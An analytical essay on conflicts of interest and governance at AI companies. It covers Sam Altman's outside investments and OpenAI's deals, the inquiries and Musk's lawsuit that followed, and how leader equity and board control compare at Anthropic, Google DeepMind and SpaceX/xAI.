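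When the companies announced the deal in May 2024, they said that Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, had led it and that OpenAI's independent directors had approved it, Fortune (2024) reported. Lightcap may well have led the work as a whole, but the announcement gave no sign that Altman had also negotiated.

Reddit's shares closed at $56.38 that day and rose as high as $64.75 after the announcement. If Altman already owned the 12.2 million shares that Confino counted in October, he was about $102 million richer at the higher share price, which is half the reported value of the contract. He would have gained this even if OpenAI had paid a fair price for the contract. Directors who check only whether the price is fair can therefore miss most of what the chief executive stands to gain, so they should also ask for an estimate of that gain.

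For Cerebras, approval by independent directors who knew about the holding should have been enough. Molo questioned Altman about the $10 billion deal, but a stake of $3.2 million, or even $20 million, is very small compared with the rest of his fortune. A rule that treated Cerebras like Helion would take up the board's time with a minor conflict.

### Leaving the other board and selling the shares

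Altman left Helion's board in March 2026. As its chairman, he had a duty to Helion's shareholders to get a high price for its electricity, while as OpenAI's chief executive he was supposed to get a low one. Resigning ended that clash of duties and removed his vote on Helion's board, but he kept his shares, so the financial conflict remained. Helion's spokesperson said he had left "to allow the companies to explore future partnerships", so the resignation allowed larger deals between two companies in which he still had a strong interest.

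Selling the shares is the only remedy that reduces *h* to zero. Altman sold his Reddit shares, but he may have done so more than a year after the deal, and by October 2024 they were worth over $1 billion. A sale protects OpenAI only in negotiations that follow it, so a board that relies on selling should require it before talks begin.

Altman's stake in Helion would be much harder to sell. Few buyers could take $4 billion of shares in a private company that has yet to sell any electricity, and other investors might lose confidence if its best-known backer left. A blind trust, in which an independent manager controls the assets, would not help much. Until the manager found a buyer, Altman would know that the trust still held Helion shares. If he won't sell, the board could refuse to let OpenAI deal with Helion. OpenAI might then lose a useful supplier, though Helion has yet to supply it with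 anything. Altman could instead keep his original investment and promise the OpenAI Foundation any gain that follows an OpenAI deal, but someone would have to work out how much of the gain the deal had caused.

Boards of listed companies usually bar their top executives from taking large stakes in outside ventures, and pay them partly in the company's own shares. OpenAI has done neither with Altman. He built much of his portfolio before he became its chief executive in 2019, but he invested $375 million in Helion in 2021, when the board could have asked him not to.

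### The congressional and state inquiries

James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman on 8 May 2026. He said the committee was investigating whether executives used charitable funds to inflate the value of companies they had an interest in. He asked for a briefing on OpenAI's audit committee and for all of OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015, and set a deadline of 22 May. No reply from OpenAI has become public. The House committee's letter lists for most of June and from mid-August to mid-September show no further letter to the company.

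Four days after Comer, ten Republican attorneys general wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest", according to the West Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. They wanted the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings closely before any stock market listing. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) reported their argument that state pension funds would probably become "forced buyers" of the shares, because they hold pooled investments that would have to include OpenAI.

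The attorneys general also cited Altman's lack of shares as a problem. They wrote that, because he has no direct equity, his interests have "only limited alignment with OpenAI's financial performance". That is a pension investor's concern, and it points towards giving him shares. An attorney general who supervises the Foundation as a charity would instead have to ask whether his investments push OpenAI away from its mission. As the overpayment example shows, a grant of shares would do little to address either concern where Helion is involved.

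Both letters came from Republicans during Musk's trial and relied on the *Journal*'s reporting. Comer had supported Musk's work for the Trump administration, and Musk's critics say he and other rivals of OpenAI are trying to turn regulators against it. That is a reason to be careful with the letters' accusations, but Altman confirmed the main facts about Helion under oath.

The SEC declined to comment on the letter. American securities rules require a company going public to describe any recent deal above $120,000 in which an executive has a material interest. OpenAI ruled out a listing in 2026, which also delayed the public disclosure that the attorneys general wanted.

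### How Musk's lawsuit ended

Musk alleged that Altman and other leaders had wrongfully profited from his donations when they turned a charity into a business. His two claims at trial were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. He sought Altman's removal and about $150 billion in damages for OpenAI's nonprofit. Altman denied trying to "steal a charity" and said he hoped the nonprofit would do even better as OpenAI did well, according to *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company* (Hairsine, 2026).

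On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had missed a three-year time limit for suing, Fortune (2026) reported. The finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed both claims. Musk said he would appeal because the jury "never actually ruled on the merits of the case", according to Arab News' *Elon Musk loses blockbuster OpenAI suit as jury says too late*.

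He was right that the court did not rule on the merits. It did not decide whether anyone had enriched himself unjustly, or whether Altman had handled the Helion, Reddit or Cerebras deals properly. Molo had used those deals to argue that Altman put his own interests first, but the suit was about what became of Musk's donations. A three-year limit probably would not block a new case about the Helion agreement of March 2026 if it were brought soon. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee the Foundation, could investigate the agreement without Musk's permission or evidence.

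## Comparing Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Before changing Altman's arrangement, OpenAI's board could look at what the leaders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI own, who can dismiss them, and whether the people with that power profit from the company. A director with a large shareholding is less likely to insist on a costly delay, because he would lose money on it just as the chief executive would.

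### Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. One of them, Dario Amodei, is its chief executive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, calculated from the company's stock market filing that each founder owned about 240 million shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company. Amodei's shares were worth about $20 billion at the $83 price of Anthropic's November 2026 public offering. The share count dates from September, includes some options, and doesn't account for any shares he sold in the offering.

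Amodei's 1.4% stake in Anthropic is small for a founder. If a delay lowered the company's value by $10 billion, he would lose about $140 million, a fifth of what a chief executive with 7% would lose. He and the other founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares.

Anthropic's directors can dismiss Amodei, and an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of them. The trust owns one special share, which earns no profits but generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At first the trust could choose only one of five directors, and that number was to rise to three as time passed or the company raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

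The trust had four trustees and an empty seat in October 2026, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. When Anthropic announced an earlier appointment, it said that existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company and that trustees have no financial stake in it. The stock market filing is worded a little more weakly, saying that the trust "is intended to operate" as a body of financially disinterested trustees.

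Those assurances cover the trustees, but the directors would vote on dismissing Amodei, and listed companies usually pay outside directors partly in shares. The trustees could also benefit indirectly. Anthropic, its staff and its founders have set aside or promised stock worth roughly $250 billion at the listing price for good causes, and have not yet chosen most of the recipients. A trustee who runs a charity might hope for some of that money. Anthropic could easily remove this doubt by barring gifts to its trustees' employers.

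The seven founders have their own special share, held through a company they own. The share earns no profits but carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders left in the company that holds it. Amodei therefore can't use it alone, and the founders can't keep it in their families forever.

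Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders will largely run Anthropic while this share lasts, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. If he is right, people who profit from the company can, by acting together, override the trustees, who don't. He also described the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. An earlier LessWrong post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, warned that a trust agreement could easily leave the trustees without real power, even if nobody intended it. The filing has since made the voting rights much clearer, but it can't show whether the trustees would prevail in a dispute with Amodei and his staff.

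### Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. He now runs it as a division of Google's parent company, Alphabet, so any shares he receives are in Alphabet. Alphabet's annual proxy statement to shareholders gives the pay and holdings of the chief executive and a few other senior officers. Hassabis has not been one of them, and his holding is undisclosed. He very probably has shares, as senior people at Google generally do.

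Even a large holding of Alphabet shares would give DeepMind's chief executive little personal reason to oppose a delay at DeepMind, because Alphabet also earns money from advertising, YouTube and cloud computing. If he had $1 billion of shares in a company worth $4 trillion, a delay that lowered the company's value by $10 billion would cost him $2.5 million.

Hassabis answers to Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, who can replace him. Alphabet pays Pichai mainly in shares, in large awards made every three years. The 2022 award was worth about $218 million, and part of it depended on how Alphabet's shareholder returns compared with those of other big companies. Pichai therefore has a stronger financial reason than most to ask whether a delay is necessary.

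Alphabet's board can dismiss Pichai, but its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes and can replace the board. They own far less than half of the shares, but theirs carry ten votes each. Fortune (2026) reported that such arrangements are common at American technology companies and that critics say they make founders less accountable. Everyone above Hassabis in this chain owns Alphabet shares. DeepMind's managers had no votes with which to insist on an independent legal structure. They negotiated for one for years until Google ended the talks, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021.

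### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok models, in 2023. While xAI was private, it did not have to disclose his stake in it. In February 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI with SpaceX shares, in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion (The Next Web, 2026). xAI and the social network X now make up SpaceX's AI segment (SpaceX, *S-1/A*). SpaceX went public in June.

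Fortune (2026) reported before the listing that Musk would have 42% of SpaceX's equity and 79% of the votes, because his Class B shares carry ten votes each and the public's Class A shares carry one. Class B holders elect a majority of the board, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Only they can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, and he owns most of the Class B shares, so nobody can dismiss him without his consent, as Axios pointed out in *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026).

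A delay that lowered SpaceX's value by $10 billion would cost Musk $4.2 billion, about 30 times what a similar loss at Anthropic would cost Amodei. The directors could not make him accept the delay, because he can replace them. SpaceX also planned to use Nasdaq's exemptions for companies with a controlling shareholder, which allow a board without a majority of independent directors.

The merger gave Musk more reason to prevent a serious accident with Grok, which could now damage a rocket and satellite business that made up four-fifths of the combined value. But SpaceX's board, which Musk chooses, now has final authority over xAI, rather than any board xAI had of its own.

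| Company and leader | Leader's share of the gains | Leader's votes as a shareholder | Who can remove the leader | Do they profit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Altman) | No direct stake, small indirect exposure | None | The board, which the OpenAI Foundation controls | The Foundation does; the directors' own holdings are undisclosed |
| Anthropic (Amodei) | About 1.4%, with 80% of it pledged | 50.1%, shared with six other founders | The board, most of which the trust elects | The trustees have no stake; directors may |
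| Google DeepMind (Hassabis) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, but very small | Pichai | Yes |
| SpaceX, including xAI (Musk) | About 42% | About 79% | Musk | Yes |

### Why votes can matter more than money

Altman testified that during the 2017 talks about a for-profit arm he was "extremely uncomfortable" with Musk's insistence on complete control of it, Bloomberg reported. Musk said he wanted control only in the early days, but Altman said Musk would not sign a contract saying so. Altman recalled that when the others asked what would happen to Musk's control if he died, Musk said that maybe he should pass it to his children.

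Musk was suing Altman when Altman gave this account, but the control Musk has since kept at SpaceX makes it easier to believe. An unfair split of the equity would only have cost the others money, and the company could have corrected it later by granting them shares. With control, Musk could have decided whether to make that correction, when to release a model and whom to fire.

Anthropic's founders have almost completely separated their votes from their financial stake. Together they own about 10% of the company. If they keep their 80% giving pledge, they will own about 2% and still control 50.1% of the general vote. According to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), a founder can give away 98% of his shares and keep his say over the special share. That could help a founder overrule investors, whether he wants to hold back a dangerous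 model or release one.

Investors have not obviously suffered from such arrangements. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that went public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class did slightly worse than comparable stocks. This may be because strong founders are better able to demand extra votes. Shareholder returns also don't measure how founders with secure control treat everyone else.

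Altman had no shares and only one vote on the board when OpenAI's directors dismissed him in November 2023. Former directors testified that they had acted because of a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". They had the legal power to dismiss him, but almost all of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them. Keeping Altman out would have risked losing most of the company, so the directors took him back.

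Anthropic's trustees could face the same threat, since its employees own shares and could leave for a competitor. Directors can use a power of removal more effectively if they have a successor whom the staff would accept and can explain their reasons immediately. OpenAI's directors had neither ready. They changed the interim chief executive within days and told the public little more than that Altman had not been candid with them.

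### Between no shares and ordinary shares

A board could give its chief executive shares but cap how much they can be worth to him. Suppose he had 1% of a company worth $852 billion, with a cap of $2 billion. His stake would be worth the full $2 billion as long as the company was worth at least $200 billion, so he would lose nothing if a delay lowered its value by $10 billion. He would still lose the whole stake if a disaster destroyed the company. Investors might object that he would gain nothing from further growth.

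A cap works only if it is low enough to take effect straight away. OpenAI's hundredfold cap on its first investors' returns was far too high for that. A company can also remove a cap once it starts to cost people money, as OpenAI did in 2025, so a board would do well to make removal require the consent of someone who owns no shares. None of the four companies is known to cap its leader's stake today.

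Another choice is to give him shares that he can't sell for, say, ten years. He would then have less reason to release a model early to lift next quarter's share price, and lawsuits over harm that took years to appear could still cost him money. But he would still have the incentives of a long-term shareholder, so if he believed that the first company to build AGI would be worth far more than the others in ten years, the restriction would not slow him down. He could also borrow against the shares and spend the money now, unless the board forbade it.

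Anthropic's founders can't sell most of their shares for up to 365 days after the November prospectus. Companies commonly accept such limits to keep the share price steady after a listing, and a year is too short to change how a founder thinks about AGI.

The founders' pledge affects what they would do with the money. If Amodei lost $140 million through a delay and kept his pledge, he would have about $28 million less for himself and $112 million less to give away. The pledge therefore reduces his conflict of interest if he mainly wants to be rich. If he mainly wants to do good, he may mind losing the $112 million more, because a donor can always find more people to help. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was convicted of fraud in 2023, had promised to give away most of his wealth. He told the *80,000 Hours* podcast in 2022 that donors should take bigger financial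 risks for roughly this reason.

The founders can also change their minds. Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that Anthropic's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and that the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. Amodei has started by moving 4.6 million shares, about 2% of his holding, into donor-advised funds, though he still votes those shares. These funds are accounts that hold money for charity until the donor recommends where to send it.

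A legally binding pledge would stop a founder from keeping the money, but he would still want the share price to rise while his charity held the shares. To remove that incentive, he would have to give the shares away permanently, and the charity would have to sell them and invest in something else. Anthropic has strengthened the incentive in its own giving. It has put 5% of the company into a charitable fund, and its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by a further 50% above a set level.

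Boards can also tie pay to targets that have nothing to do with profit. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX granted Musk a billion extra shares that he will receive only if the company's market value reaches $7.5 trillion and at least a million people live in a permanent colony on Mars. Safety is much harder to measure than a colony's population, and a leader paid for safety may improve the score without making anything safer. If the bonus depends on having few serious incidents, the leader gains when nobody finds or reports them. If it depends on outside testing before each release, the leader can collect it whatever the testers find.

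Microsoft announced in 2024 that part of its senior executives' pay would depend on progress in cybersecurity, where a company can at least check whether it has fixed known weaknesses. None of the four AI companies has publicly tied its leader's pay to AI safety in this way. A company could set aside a fixed sum and let people who own no shares in it decide, five years later, how much of the sum the leader had earned. By then they would know more about the results of his decisions, though he would also have had five years to win them over.
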